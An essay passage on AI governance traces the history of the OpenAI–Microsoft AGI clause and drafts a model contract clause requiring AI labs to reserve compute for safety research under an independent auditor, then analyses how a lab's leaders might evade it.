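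The best-known capability trigger in an AI contract, the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, did not last. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology from before OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the later changes. A later agreement reportedly tied AGI to the ability to earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft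 would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the clause.

The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. That made sense in a contract where OpenAI might gain by declaring it too early. A lab with a reserve would gain by delaying the declaration that it had reached its threshold, so a similar panel might wait indefinitely. The reserve should instead start by default unless an independent auditor regularly certifies that the lab is still below the threshold. If the lab obstructed the auditor and so went uncertified, the reserve would start.

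### A model clause

The clause below uses the AI Futures Project's percentages and its Automated Coder threshold. The full reserve lasts 30 months because takeoff lasts that long in Gan's model under similar floors. The other numbers are illustrative.

1. Each month, the lab gives safety research at least 5 percent of its compute, or at least 25 percent while the full reserve is in force.
2. Compute means all chip time that the lab and its affiliates own, rent or direct, in H100-equivalent hours, including idle chips and failed runs. Safety research receives the same mix of chips as capability research.
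3. The full reserve starts on the earliest of these dates: when the lab or the auditor finds that AI can do all the work of the lab's software engineers; when 90 days have passed since the auditor last certified that it cannot; or January 1, 2029.
4. The full reserve ends 30 months after the auditor confirms that AI can do all of that work.
5. Research counts if the lab publishes its results and code within 60 days, except for redactions that the auditor approves. Safety research that outside nonprofits choose and carry out on donated compute also counts. Monitoring customers does not.
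6. A trust with no financial stake in the lab appoints the auditor and pays it from money that the lab deposits two years ahead. The auditor has access to all compute records and unreleased models, may interview staff in private, and publishes the safety share every month.
7. The lab may reduce the full reserve to 10 percent if the auditor finds that a rival without a similar reserve has overtaken it. Any other reduction requires the consent of the auditor and of the nonprofits named in this agreement.
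8. If the lab falls short, it adds one and a half times the missing percentage points to the next month's share. The named nonprofits may sue to enforce this agreement.

### How a lab might try to escape it

The clause sets a share for every month, so the lab's leaders could not postpone most of the compute to a later year, as OpenAI's pledge allowed, even if they came to believe that they would lose the race without the reserved chips. The clause measures any shortfall in percentage points of the lab's compute because a fixed number of chip-hours would become easier to make up as the lab grew. If the lab's compute doubled every six months, making up a fixed number of chip-hours six months late would take half the share of its compute that it would have taken on time.

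The lab could gain at most 90 days by delaying the auditor. In Gan's model, the first 90 days of a full-speed takeoff cover only about 4 percent of the capability range, so the delay would do limited harm. If AI progress stalled, the lab would, because of the date in the third term, have to pay for a large reserve, which it might not need, until the auditor and the nonprofits agreed to reduce it.

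The lab would gain more by disguising capability research as safety research. It could use the results for 60 days before publishing them, a valuable head start late in takeoff. A shorter deadline would reduce the advantage but leave less time to check the work and remove dangerous details. The lab could also fill the reserve with large, publishable but unimportant experiments while its best researchers worked on capabilities. The clause fixes the amount of compute, so the lab would need a separate commitment on staff.

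The definition of compute also leaves out the chips that an independent company uses to produce AI-generated training data for sale to the lab, so the clause would need the AI Futures Project's ban on buying such data.

A lab that wanted a lawful way out of its reserve would probably claim that a rival had overtaken it. The auditor would rule on the claim, and safety work would keep 10 percent even if the claim succeeded. One careless rival could still weaken the reserve at every lab that had signed, but few labs would be likely to sign without this exit.

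The lab could also break the agreement openly and let the nonprofits sue. The monthly figures would make the breach obvious, which is an improvement on OpenAI's pledge, but the takeoff could be over before a court ruled. A cloud provider holding the chips in a separate account could immediately refuse to release them. But if the lab ran its own data centres, its executives could take the chips back.
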